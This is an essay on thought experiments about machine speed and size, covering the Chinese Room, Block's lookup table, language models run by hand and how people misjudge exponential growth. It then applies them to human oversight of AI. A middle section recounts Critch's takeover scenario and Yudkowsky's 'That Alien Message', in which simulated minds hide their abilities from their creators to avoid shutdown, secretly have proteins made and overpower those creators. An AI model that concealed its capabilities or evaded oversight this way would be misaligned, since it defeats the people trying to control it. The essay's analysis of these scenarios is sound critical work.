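How much a machine loses by being slow depends on the task. A chess program that takes a day over each move will lose every game played with a five-minute clock, but it could still win by post. Searle's Chinese Room is more like postal chess, because the people outside hand in their questions and wait, and nothing in the story requires a quick response. If the same man had to control a robot from inside it, he would be too slow to react to events around it.

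Running the same program also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. A system's actions in the world affect its later inputs, so if the fast machine catches a cup and the slow one doesn't, their inputs differ from then on, and so do their outputs. People who want to follow a fast system's reasoning by hand therefore need a record of its inputs, and they are studying reasoning that has already happened.

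### Maudlin's thousand-year steps

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined an even slower system, a computer that carries out one step every thousand years. Its parts lie scattered for 999 of those years, and somebody puts them together just in time for the next step. A computation that supports a brief toothache in a faster machine might take billions of years in this one.

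Maudlin was examining the theory that running the right program is sufficient for consciousness. A computational description specifies the order of a machine's states and what the machine would have done with different data, but not when each state occurs. So if the theory is true, the scattered machine has the toothache too. Maudlin found this "exceedingly odd" but could see no way to turn that reaction into a rational objection. He gave no more weight to the feeling that water pipes or beer cans can't be conscious, because he found it equally incomprehensible that neurons can be.

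Maudlin rejected the computational theory of consciousness for a different reason, so he didn't conclude that the scattered machine is conscious. He designed a machine called Olympia, in which a moving arm fills and empties a row of water troughs in the order some conscious program requires. Many idle copies of a complete computer are attached to the troughs, and one would start up and take over if the water in any trough were not at the expected level. In the actual run, the levels are always as expected, so the copies never move. Yet on the computational theory, Olympia counts as running the program only because the copies are there. A sliver of metal that kept them from starting would therefore end Olympia's consciousness without changing anything that happens. Maudlin thought this absurd. His argument doesn't depend on how fast the arm moves, so it doesn't rely on our intuitions about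 speed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Maudlin as disagreeing with Dennett, and adds that Searle's claim was about understanding, not quick-wittedness. Meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we had never understood our own languages.

Most of what Dennett and Maudlin say is compatible. Dennett's slow machine can't steer a body, but that depends on its surroundings as well as on the machine. Maudlin was asking only about the machine, and whether experience could accompany a sequence of states however long the sequence took. Both could be right, since a machine made of beer cans might feel pain and still be too slow to act on it. A disagreement remains over the word "mind". Dennett was willing to say that the fast machine "was literally a mind" but not that its slow twin was, because he thought that a mind has no important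 powers beyond those that guide a body through life. He also allowed, though, that a program too slow for practical use could still show scientists what intelligence consists of.

The same distinction applies to supervision. A clerk who repeats a recorded computation can find out what the fast system produced, but not whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

### Slow-motion pictures that alarm

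The thought experiments discussed so far slow the machine down, but others keep it fast and slow down the people, usually to show how dangerous an AI could be.

Andrew Critch, a researcher who has spent years trying to persuade people that AI could kill everyone, found that they kept asking how it would happen. When he gave them one story, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stopped worrying. So he began by showing them a slow-motion film of a train arriving at a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He then asked them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions and act ten million times faster than people do. For those systems, the year would last ten million years. Humans would be more like plants or rocks to them, and they could take humans apart for fuel or carbon. Critch added that human civilisation hasn't shown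 much regard for plants or wildlife.

The film shows only a small fraction of this difference. One viewer calculated from the frame rates that it runs about 26 times slower than life, though others had estimated a hundred. At ten million times human speed, one second would last nearly four months.

The figure of ten million comes from comparing a transistor, which can switch about a billion times a second, with a neuron, which can fire about a hundred times a second. A mind made of transistors wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because each step of thought might take a great many transistor operations. Inferring the speed of a whole from the speed of its parts has failed before. Churchland and Churchland noted in 1990 that signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet the brain was much quicker on realistic vision problems. Today's chatbots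 write perhaps ten or a hundred times faster than a person talks. Critics also point out that chips running at enormous speed would need a lot of power and cooling.

Critch's defenders reply that a hundredfold speedup would be alarming enough. In a war or a commercial contest, the slower side would get less than four days of thinking for every year the faster side had.

A more important objection is that thinking faster doesn't make everything else faster. Motors still take time to turn, cells to grow, and people to reply. An AI might fire a military drone without waiting for a human operator to confirm the target, but the drone would still fly at its ordinary speed, and moving it a hundred times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy. Even messages would seem slow to a mind like the one Critch describes, which runs at ten million times human speed. Light needs about a fifteenth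 of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than a week to such a mind, and waiting an hour for an email reply would feel like over a thousand years.

Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. If a fraction *p* of a job consists of thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A project that needs 90 days of thought and 10 days of waiting for experiments would take about 11 days if thought were a hundred times faster, and 10 days and about one second if thought were ten million times faster. It hardly matters which speedup is realistic for this project, because neither can make it more than ten times faster. It matters much more for a job that is all thinking, such as looking for a flaw in a piece of software, because the whole job speeds up as much as the thinking does.

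The formula treats the 10 days as fixed, but Critch's defenders deny that they are. Someone with centuries to plan could choose better experiments and need fewer of them. A fast AI could also talk to thousands of people at once, considering every sentence from several angles before it spoke, so one person's slowness would delay only that conversation. It could earn money at many jobs and hire people to do physical work. And if waiting for human approval slows a company or an army down, its competitors have a reason to stop asking for approval. These replies make it likely that the delays would shrink, but they don't establish by how much, which has to be worked out for each kind of task.

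Speed also has no bearing on what an AI wants. People move much faster than trees, and they have cut down some forests and protected others. Critch's picture is frightening only if we also assume that the AIs care as little about people as a logging company cares about an individual tree. That assumption may be correct, but the slow-motion film doesn't support it, so it needs a separate argument. Others worry that the film leads people to imagine an AI as a fast human, when it might differ from us in more important ways.

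### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" puts the reader among the fast thinkers. In a later version, adapted for a video and reviewed by Yudkowsky, the stars begin to flicker over an Earth where one person in a thousand is an Einstein. Each flicker carries one bit of information. The message stops after about four million bits and resumes ten years later. The people of this Earth work out that they are receiving pictures of a universe with different physics, one frame each decade, and they understand most of that physics after four frames. Much later they realise they are living in a computer simulation, run by tentacled beings who are not especially bright and who are trying to teach them the word "rock".

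The simulated people hide how clever they are, because the beings running the simulation could switch them off. They get access to the beings' version of the internet, study their science, and send a few emails that cause someone to make proteins for them. The proteins assemble into tiny machines that the people control, and soon afterwards they defeat the beings, who never suspected anything. By the time the people are ready to send for the proteins, they have been at work for a million years, while only about three hours have passed outside the simulation, so they are roughly three billion times faster than their creators.

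The story is a useful corrective to the Chinese Room because it shows the reader what a slow world might look like from inside a fast one. Whole civilisations have time to study the slow beings during a few hours in which those beings notice nothing.

But the heroes of the story also have advantages that an AI might not have. They have their own universe in which to compute and do experiments, while an AI has only the computers that people let it use, at least until it acquires more. They also learn an implausible amount from a few pictures. A bit of information can at best halve one's uncertainty, so sixteen million bits could in principle settle a great deal, but only if they are relevant to the question. At one point the people infer how the beings reproduce, and critics object that a video of someone handling a rock would fit countless different biologies. More time to think doesn't help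 them choose between theories that all predict the same pictures. And the beings in the story have apparently never made such a simulation before, whereas people would have had experience with many weaker AIs and might be wary.

Some readers accept these criticisms and still think the story gives a fair idea of why an unaligned AI far more capable than people would be a problem. Its plot also allows for the physical delays that critics of Critch's picture insist on. Making the proteins takes three days, 24 times as long as everything that came before, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten it. The beings could have intervened during that time but didn't, because nobody had given them a reason to. The plan's success therefore depends on secrecy at least as much as on speed.

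### What slow motion does to viewers

Critch reported trying his comparison of people to plants on about 30 people, roughly half of whom also watched the film. All of them seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison, and those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong. This is some evidence that the film holds people's attention and makes them think for themselves, as Critch wanted. It can't show that their beliefs became more accurate. Critch chose who saw the film, judged the results himself from memory, and looked for ideas about disaster but not about what might prevent one.

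Slow-motion film can also affect judgement in ways its makers don't intend. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched fouls in slow motion tended to choose heavier punishments. It cites earlier work by Caruso and colleagues in which slow motion made a violent act look more deliberate, apparently because the attacker seemed to have more time to think. The evidence is mixed. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no overall difference in how elite officials rated intent, and left open whether the same is true of ordinary viewers.

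If slow motion does have this effect, it misleads viewers about footballers, whose brains run at normal speed however slowly the film plays. A fast AI really would have the extra time to think. But the figures in Critch's film are people, and on the evidence of Morewedge and colleagues, viewers will tend to see less of a mind in them because they barely move. That helps viewers imagine seeing humans as plants, but the tendency is one that human viewers have, and an AI that understood people need not make the same mistake.

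## Size and cost: lookup tables, networks run by hand, and exponential growth

Philosophers often say that a person could carry out some computation "in principle", meaning that nothing in logic prevents it. That may be true both of a job that would take one clerk a year and of a job that would need more paper than there is matter in the universe. Searle never says how big the rule book in his Chinese room is. Its size depends on the kind of rules it contains, and critics disagree about whether the size affects what the thought experiment proves.

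### The rule book as a table

The simplest rule book is a lookup table, which lists every message the man might receive and the reply he should give to it. Gyges, in *Building the Chinese Room*, worked out how large this book would be if messages had up to 100 characters and used only the 20,000 most common Chinese characters. There are 20,000 choices for each of the 100 places, so the number of full-length messages is

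20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per entry, the book would need the atoms of 10³⁵⁰ such universes. Even travelling at the speed of light, the man couldn't reach the right page before the universe ended.

This book has no memory, so it gives the same reply to a message whatever came before. To hold a conversation, a table needs an entry for every possible conversation so far. Ned Block, who also invented the telephone nation, described a machine with such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He designed it for an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A very large team of programmers first writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha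 would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything, but he thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner workings.

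Block considered the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. He supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word English sentences. If an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He thought the machine might be physically possible if matter can be divided without limit. But his main answer was that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. This is a fair answer, since one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition.

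That answer wouldn't be fair from someone who had to get a job done. Suppose a company says its chatbot can be trusted because testers could, in principle, try it on every possible message. The results of those tests would fill Gyges's book. In practice the testers can try only a tiny fraction of the messages, so they need some reason to think the chatbot will behave the same way on the rest.

### Whether the table would show anything

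The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought that Block's machine would prove nothing even if it existed. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he first made the table larger by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words. He estimated about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. Over 50 turns, the number of entries would have more than 17,000 digits. But he was willing to imagine a universe with room for all of them, and his main objections were about how anyone would fill in the table.

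McDermott argued that if people wrote the replies, the judge would be talking to those people with a delay. He imagined a crowd of actors who prepare Aunt Bertha's answers to everything the judge might say next. The actors could work anywhere from one turn to the whole hour ahead. He saw no point in that range at which the judge would stop talking to the actors and start talking to a machine, so he ruled out any table whose replies were written by people.

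McDermott then suggested another way to make the table. Suppose scientists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. Compilers, which are programs that rewrite other programs, routinely do some of a program's work in advance so that it runs faster. With unlimited resources, a compiler could work out the model's reply to every possible input and turn the model into the table through a long series of small changes, none of which would affect its replies. McDermott could find no plausible point in the series at which the program would lose its intelligence. He concluded that if the original model had mental states, we can't rule out that the table has them too. He thought it was a mistake to dismiss the table by comparing the program to a person who looks things up, and he saw the same mistake in Searle's Chinese Room argument.

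The argument from small changes is weak because many small changes can together remove something that no single one removes, as when someone takes away a heap of sand grain by grain. The compiler also has to work out what the modelled Aunt Bertha would say in every possible conversation, so any thinking behind an entry might have happened while the compiler was making it. The table would then only be a recording, as McDermott said of the table made by actors. But he was right that the simplicity of the lookup doesn't settle the matter. Block's comparison with a toaster relies on an intuition about a table far too large for anyone to picture.

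### Polynomial and exponential growth

Gyges's table is so large because each extra character multiplies its size by 20,000. Computer scientists classify methods by how quickly the time or memory they need grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth is *polynomial* if it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². For example, multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught at school takes about *n*² steps. Growth is *exponential* if adding one to *n* multiplies the time or memory needed by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ, which doubles each time.

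If a clerk takes ten seconds over each step, the two kinds of method compare as follows:

| Size of problem (*n*) | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 20 | 67 minutes | 4 months |
| 50 | 7 hours | 360 million years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 × 10²³ years |

A faster worker makes little difference when the number of steps grows exponentially. In the time the clerk needs for a problem of size *n*, a machine a billion times faster could solve one about 30,000 times larger if the problem takes *n*² steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the machine could only increase *n* by about 30.

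In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argued that philosophers have learned a great deal from the theory of what is computable and too little from the theory of what is efficiently computable. Almost every problem people want to solve is computable, so knowing that a problem is computable doesn't tell them much. Turing proved that no general process can decide whether a formula is provable, but we can decide whether it has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying every string of symbols up to that length. With only two symbols to choose from, a search for proofs 1,000 symbols long would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and only black holes and radiation would be left in the universe long before it finished. The logician Kurt Gödel saw in 1956 that a fast method for this problem would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

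Aaronson draws the line between polynomial and exponential growth to avoid distinctions that are too fine or too coarse. Whether a method takes *n* steps or 2*n* may depend on minor details of the machine. Distinguishing only between finite and infinite leaves out important differences, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. A jigsaw puzzle may take all day to solve, but anyone can see at a glance whether it is finished. The theoretical case for debate relies on a difference of this kind. Aaronson's line is still imperfect, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but quite fast for most purposes. Such methods seldom come up in practice.

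Aaronson used a lookup table to examine arguments about AI. He assumed that nobody would need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation to decide whether someone is conscious, which is very generous, since people usually decide after a short exchange. The number of possible conversations is then finite, and a finite table could hold a humanlike reply to each. Roger Penrose had tried to prove that computers will never pass the Turing test by showing that some things aren't computable, but the table shows that uncomputability alone can't prove this. Someone who agrees with Penrose would have to claim that every program able to pass needs exponential resources, as the table does. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for that claim, though he doubted that anyone could soon prove or disprove it. The claim looks much less plausible now that chatbots hold long, fluent conversations using computers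 that fit in a building.

### What a smaller rule book must contain

Gyges next asked how someone could make the book smaller. Most strings of Chinese characters are gibberish, so one rule can tell the man to answer "What?" to all of them. For the rest, the book's author has to find patterns. One rule might cover any question about a person mentioned earlier, but to write it, the author needs to know which words refer to people. Gyges concluded that nobody can shrink the book without putting understanding into it.

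Part of this conclusion follows from counting. If a million-page book produces good replies to more messages than there are atoms in the universe, most of its pages must help with a vast number of different messages. Its rules must treat those messages as alike in some respect that matters to the reply. A lookup table needs no such structure because it handles each message separately. Aaronson reports that several of Searle's critics similarly argued that a compact program would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason, much as a mind does.

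What this implies about consciousness is less clear. If those critics are right, a table and a program could give the same replies, but only the program would be conscious, because it is compact. Aaronson admitted that this idea appealed to his pride as a complexity theorist, but he was reluctant to take a position on "such a weighty matter".

Block imagined a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body, and so predicts what you would type in reply to any message. The amount of computation needn't grow exponentially, because the computer solves the same equations over and over. Block still thought that it wouldn't be intelligent, since it would only be calculating the paths of particles in order to mimic you. A defender of the systems reply could answer that the simulated particles include a simulated brain, which does the thinking. So people can agree that a program is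 compact and full of structure and still disagree about whether it has a mind.

Gyges argued that Searle's room is impossible, because a rule book simple enough to lack understanding could never produce good Chinese. This is a good objection to a room that uses a lookup table. But Searle allowed the man in the room any program, and language models show that a program for fluent Chinese can be small enough to write down. A model with 400 billion weights, printed at 1,000 weights to a page, would fill about 800,000 volumes of 500 pages each, about as many as a large library holds.

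### A language model run by hand

The man could find any page in this library, but he would need a very long time to write a reply. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by some other number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per weight. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so they need fewer.) At ten seconds per operation, one person working without a break would need:

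- 2 × 400 billion = 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token
- 8 × 10¹¹ × 10 seconds = 8 × 10¹² seconds, or roughly 250,000 years

This assumes that he keeps his working from earlier tokens instead of redoing it. If eight billion people split the operations equally and could all work at once, each would do 100, and the token would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A reply of 500 tokens would take the lone clerk more than 120 million years and all of humanity about six days.

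Both cases take 8 × 10¹² seconds of labour per token, and only the elapsed time differs. A writer can therefore make the same computation sound absurdly slow or fairly quick by choosing the number of clerks, but neither description is evidence of whether the model understands anything. "It would take only 17 minutes" may be true of the elapsed time, but it leaves out the more than two billion hours of labour needed for a single token.

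Running a language model takes an enormous amount of computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Each new token takes about as much work as the last one, plus some extra for comparing it with everything that came before. In Gyges's table, each additional character multiplies the number of entries by 20,000. This difference in growth is why companies can run language models on real computers but nobody will ever build Block's machine.

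Even eight billion perfect clerks couldn't finish in 17 minutes, because a network does its arithmetic in layers, and each layer depends on the results of the one before. Suppose each layer involves adding up lists of 10,000 products. The clerks can add pairs of numbers simultaneously, but each round only halves the length of the list, so they need 14 rounds. At ten seconds per step, each layer takes ten seconds for the multiplications and 140 for the additions. A network of 100 layers would therefore take at least 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours, however many clerks worked on it.

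The clerks would also have to send one another their results, which would take far longer by post, the method Foreman's clerks use. If they made one mistake in every million operations, they would make 800,000 mistakes per token. Many would be too small to change which word comes out, but others might not be, and experiments in which people divide up a task have shown how errors can build up from one step to the next.

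### How badly people judge exponential growth

When told that something is possible "in principle", readers must judge for themselves how far it is from being practical. Experiments suggest that they often misjudge this badly when the quantity involved grows exponentially. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

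Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the pattern behind these errors. People seem to multiply by a constant factor, but one that is far too small. If the true series grows as e^(*bx*), their answers fit α·e^(β*bx*), with α close to 1 and β usually below 0.2. For example, if something triples at every step, it will be 243 times larger after five steps, but someone with a β of 0.2 would expect it to be only three times larger.

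As the title of that paper indicates, showing people more of the series doesn't help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers went down instead of up. About a quarter of the people who saw decreasing numbers answered correctly.

Later researchers have found the same bias with graphs. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight-line trends accurately, but underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy. A logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks like a straight line, does not fully correct this bias. In an experiment reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people shown an ordinary scale underestimated future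 growth, while those shown a logarithmic one overestimated it.

In March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed people to a great deal of talk about exponential growth, Schonger and Sele (2021) ran the experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*. They told 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, about a country with 974 infections and asked how many it would have in 30 days. They excluded students of subjects such as mathematics and physics, and asked participants not to use calculators. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day. The correct answer was about a million, but the group's median guess was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. The other group read that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median guess was 256,000. Most students in both groups believed that the others had guessed too low, so knowing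 about the bias did not protect them from it.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the United States that same month. In the first, people estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some people estimated only the number 15 days later, while others first estimated the number for every third day before then. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher than the first group's.

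These experiments involve much smaller quantities than the thought experiments. The students in Switzerland had to imagine something growing about a thousandfold, and nobody has tested whether people can tell 10⁸⁰ from 10⁴³⁰. It would be surprising if people did better with the larger numbers. If they have the same bias with those numbers, they will tend to think that an exhaustive table, or an HCH tree that branches at every level, is closer to being practical than it is.

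The hand-run network is different because the number of operations it needs is very large but doesn't grow exponentially. But people have trouble with large numbers too. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people's difficulty grasping amounts such as millions and billions impaired their understanding of government spending. Someone who hears that a model needs 800 billion operations for each token may understand little more than that the number is big.

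Going one step at a time, as Lammers and colleagues had people do, also makes the size of Gyges's table easier to grasp. Messages of one character need 20,000 entries, two characters need 400 million, and three need eight trillion. At 19 characters, less than a fifth of the length Gyges allowed, the table already has more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

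## How to test such a thought experiment, with cases that worked and failed

Searle made the man in his room human-sized, slow and ignorant of Chinese, but he could have chosen other details. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's article in *The Mind's I* (1981) with a commentary in which they treated such details as adjustable. A reader can change one detail at a time to find out which ones produce the intuition.

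Hofstadter and Dennett listed five features of a simulated mind that a thought experiment can vary: what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies a brain, how big it is, what sort of "demon" carries out the steps, and how fast the demon works. In Searle's room, the simulation is made of paper and copies a mind at the level of concepts, and a human-sized demon carries out one operation every few seconds. John Haugeland had changed all five features. He imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals, and a demon small and fast enough to run between them and deliver every signal on time. Searle agreed that this woman still understands things, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett then enlarged her brain to the size of the Earth and slowed the demon to a human pace. They thought that anyone who had credited the woman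 with understanding before should still do so.

Searle's two verdicts are consistent, because he believes the material matters, and the woman has neurons while the room has only paper. But the demon in her head needn't understand a word she says, and Searle didn't count that against her. So even on his own view, the worker's ignorance can't determine whether the whole system understands.

An intuition fails this test if it changes when it should not. Running a language model by hand sounds absurd with one clerk and almost practical with eight billion, although the total work is the same. An intuition also fails if it stays the same when it should change. A rule book that fills a library and one that would need more atoms than the universe contains may both seem to a reader like very big books, although only the first could exist.

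To say which changes *should* matter, we need a theory of the subject, and people may disagree about that too. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett objected to Searle's description of the system as a man and "bits of paper". He suggested picturing a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like something that could have powers the man lacks. Searle replied that he had always assumed a very large number of bits of paper, and that a system as big as the Library of Congress still has no way of attaching meaning to its symbols. Changing the system's size showed how much a reader's intuition depends on size, but it couldn't settle whether understanding depends on size too.

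### Settings that matter for oversight

When the question is whether people can supervise a machine, some other knobs matter more. Suppose a company lets an AI system make its payments, and argues that this is safe because a careful accountant could check each one. We can test the argument by varying the following settings:

- Speed. If a payment leaves in a second and the accountant needs an hour, she can discover a theft but not prevent it.
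- The number of workers. A thousand accountants would shorten the wait, but two payments that look suspicious only when seen together might go to different people.
- What each worker understands. An accountant who knows what a payment is for can object to it, while one who only checks the addition can't.
- The error rate. If she makes one mistake in every thousand steps, a check of ten steps will be free of mistakes 99% of the time. A check of 10,000 steps will be free of them about once in 22,000 attempts.
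- Who chooses the inputs. An accountant who catches 99.9% of ordinary errors may catch none of the payments designed by someone who has studied how she works.
- Whether the process interacts with a changing world. Each payment may affect what suppliers do next, so if she holds one up, the later payments will not be the ones the system would otherwise have made.
- What the steps cost. If a check costs $50 and the typical payment is $20, the company will soon stop checking.

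The company's argument might be sound for ten payments a day but worthless for ten million. "An accountant could check each one" sounds equally true in both cases, so the company has to say how many payments a day it has in mind.

### Opposite thought experiments

Another test is to look for a similar thought experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. Norton's *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* describes three such pairs from the history of physics. He argues that anyone who trusts thought experiments must be able to explain why at least one of each pair fails, just as an experimenter must be able to explain a spurious result.

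One pair of thought experiments concerns a spinning disk. Einstein imagined measuring it with short rods. According to special relativity, a moving rod shrinks in the direction of its motion, so rods laid along the rim shrink while rods laid along the diameter do not. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and its measured length is more than π times the diameter. Joseph Petzold wrote to Einstein in 1919 with the opposite result. He pictured the disk as nested rings, each of which shrinks along its length as it spins, which would make the rim less than π times the diameter.

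Einstein's argument is clearly the better of the two. To someone standing beside the disk, ordinary geometry still holds, so the rim's length must be π times its diameter. Petzold's rings therefore can't shrink along their length and keep the same diameter. Einstein's shrunken rods cause no such conflict, and his result helped lead him to general relativity.

Another of Norton's pairs starts from a helicopter rotor. If we double its radius and halve its speed, it moves twice as much air per second at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. If we repeat this forever, we end with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces the original lift. But if we start with a rotor at rest and keep doubling its size, the lift is zero at every stage, so the infinite rotor at rest should produce none. Neither argument settles the question, because the lift depends on how we approach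 the limit, and "an infinite rotor at rest" doesn't specify that. Anyone who appeals to an overseer with unlimited time should check for the same problem, since there is more than one way to give a person more and more time.

Two thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions can also both fail. Aristotle argued that the universe can't be infinite, because an infinitely long pointer turning towards an infinite line would have to cross it, yet there would be no first position at which it did. But a pointer can cross a line without a first crossing position. Archytas argued that the universe can't be finite, because someone at the edge could stretch out a stick. But a finite space doesn't need an edge, and the surface of a globe has none.

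The philosopher Paul Thagard has proposed that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. If that were true, thought experiments would never favour either side. But the disk shows that the opposites are not always equal, so finding one is a reason to look for a faulty step rather than to discard both. For example, Cole's conscious neurons are a good opposite to the Chinese Room because we know that their doubts about the whole brain are mistaken.

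The same search is useful for thought experiments about oversight. The patient overseer makes slow thought look like an advantage, and Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" makes it look fatal. The two differ in an unstated premise about whether the fast party waits. The overseer can take a thousand years because nothing happens until the judgement is ready, whereas the slow beings in the story are beaten before they know there is anything to judge.

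### Whether thought experiments are arguments

Norton can expect to find a faulty step because he thinks thought experiments in science are simply arguments in picturesque form. He argues that pure thought can only transform what we already know about the world, and that the only reliable way he knows to do this is to reason from premises to a conclusion. For example, he rewrites Einstein's disk as six short lines, four of which are premises about geometry and moving rods. He claims that every thought experiment he knows of can be rewritten this way, and that a single exception would refute him.

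James Robert Brown disagrees. In *Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?*, he argues that some thought experiments give us insight into nature without relying, even implicitly, on knowledge gained through observation. Brown believes that the laws of nature exist in a realm of their own, like Plato's Forms, and that a good thought experiment lets us perceive them directly. He points out that people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone knew how vision works. Norton answers that we have always known a good deal about when eyesight fails, such as in weak light. We have no comparable way to tell when someone has misperceived a law of nature, so Brown's account doesn't help us choose between two thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions.

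Tamar Gendler's objection is more modest. She thinks that imagining a case like Galileo's falling bodies can reorganise a person's concepts in a way that an argument alone can't. Aristotle's followers believed that heavier bodies fall faster, and also that a heavy body tied to a light one would fall at a speed between the two. But the tied pair is heavier than either body, so by the first belief it should fall fastest. Norton replies that arguments also reorganise concepts. Bertrand Russell changed the concept of a set by deriving a contradiction from the principle that every property defines one.

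*Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues against Norton that, by his own empiricist standards, the logical form of a thought experiment never justifies it in any deep sense.

Dennett also seems to contradict Norton. In *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett (1996) says that intuition pumps are "not arguments, they're stories", and that they are fine if people use them correctly. But Norton's thesis is about science, and he has a low opinion of thought experiments in philosophy. The two could agree that a story is only as trustworthy as the argument someone can extract from it. That is the right standard for oversight even if Brown can perceive laws of nature, because a company can't ask the public to rely on its engineers' perception that an AI system is safe. It has to state its premises so that other people can check for false ones.

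### A success: Turing's clerk

Turing imagined a clerk with pencil and paper to work out which functions anyone can compute by following rules. Changing most details of the setup doesn't change the answer. A function counts as computable if the clerk would eventually reach the right value, so it doesn't matter how long each step takes. A thousand clerks can't compute anything that one can't, because one clerk could do the next step of each clerk's work in turn. The clerk doesn't need to understand the calculation. It also doesn't matter who chooses the inputs, even if it's an adversary, because the method has to give the right value for all of them.

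Hofstadter and Dennett rely on Turing's related theorem that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and that the only difference users could notice is speed.

Errors matter more, because Turing assumed that the clerk makes none. If mistakes occur at a fixed rate and go uncorrected, a long enough calculation will almost certainly go wrong. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) describes fault-tolerant computation, the theory of how to run arbitrarily long calculations reliably on hardware that fails at a fixed rate. The clerk can therefore make occasional mistakes if the procedure includes enough checking.

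Turing's result would fail for a clerk who did each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step took a minute, he would finish infinitely many steps in two minutes and could then report whether any given calculation ever ends, which no ordinary clerk can do in general. We need physics to rule him out, since his pencil would soon have to move faster than light. Turing's conclusion holds at every speed that a real worker or machine could have.

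Turing's clerk is a counterexample to Dennett's 2013 advice, quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. The clerk has unlimited paper and time, which no real clerk has, yet few thought experiments have been more useful. Those departures do no harm because Turing was asking what could *ever* be computed.

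### A failure: Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell imagined another tireless worker in an 1867 letter, which Kastner (2025) quotes in *Maxwell's Demon*. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole, and a being who can see every molecule opens and closes the hole with a weightless slide. It lets slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A. A becomes hotter and B colder, although nobody has done any work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

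This would break the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many arrangements of the molecules fit what we can observe about the gas, and sorting the molecules reduces it. Each of the demon's steps looks trivial, as the clerk's do. If the demon can sort one molecule without using energy, it seems that it could sort them all that way.

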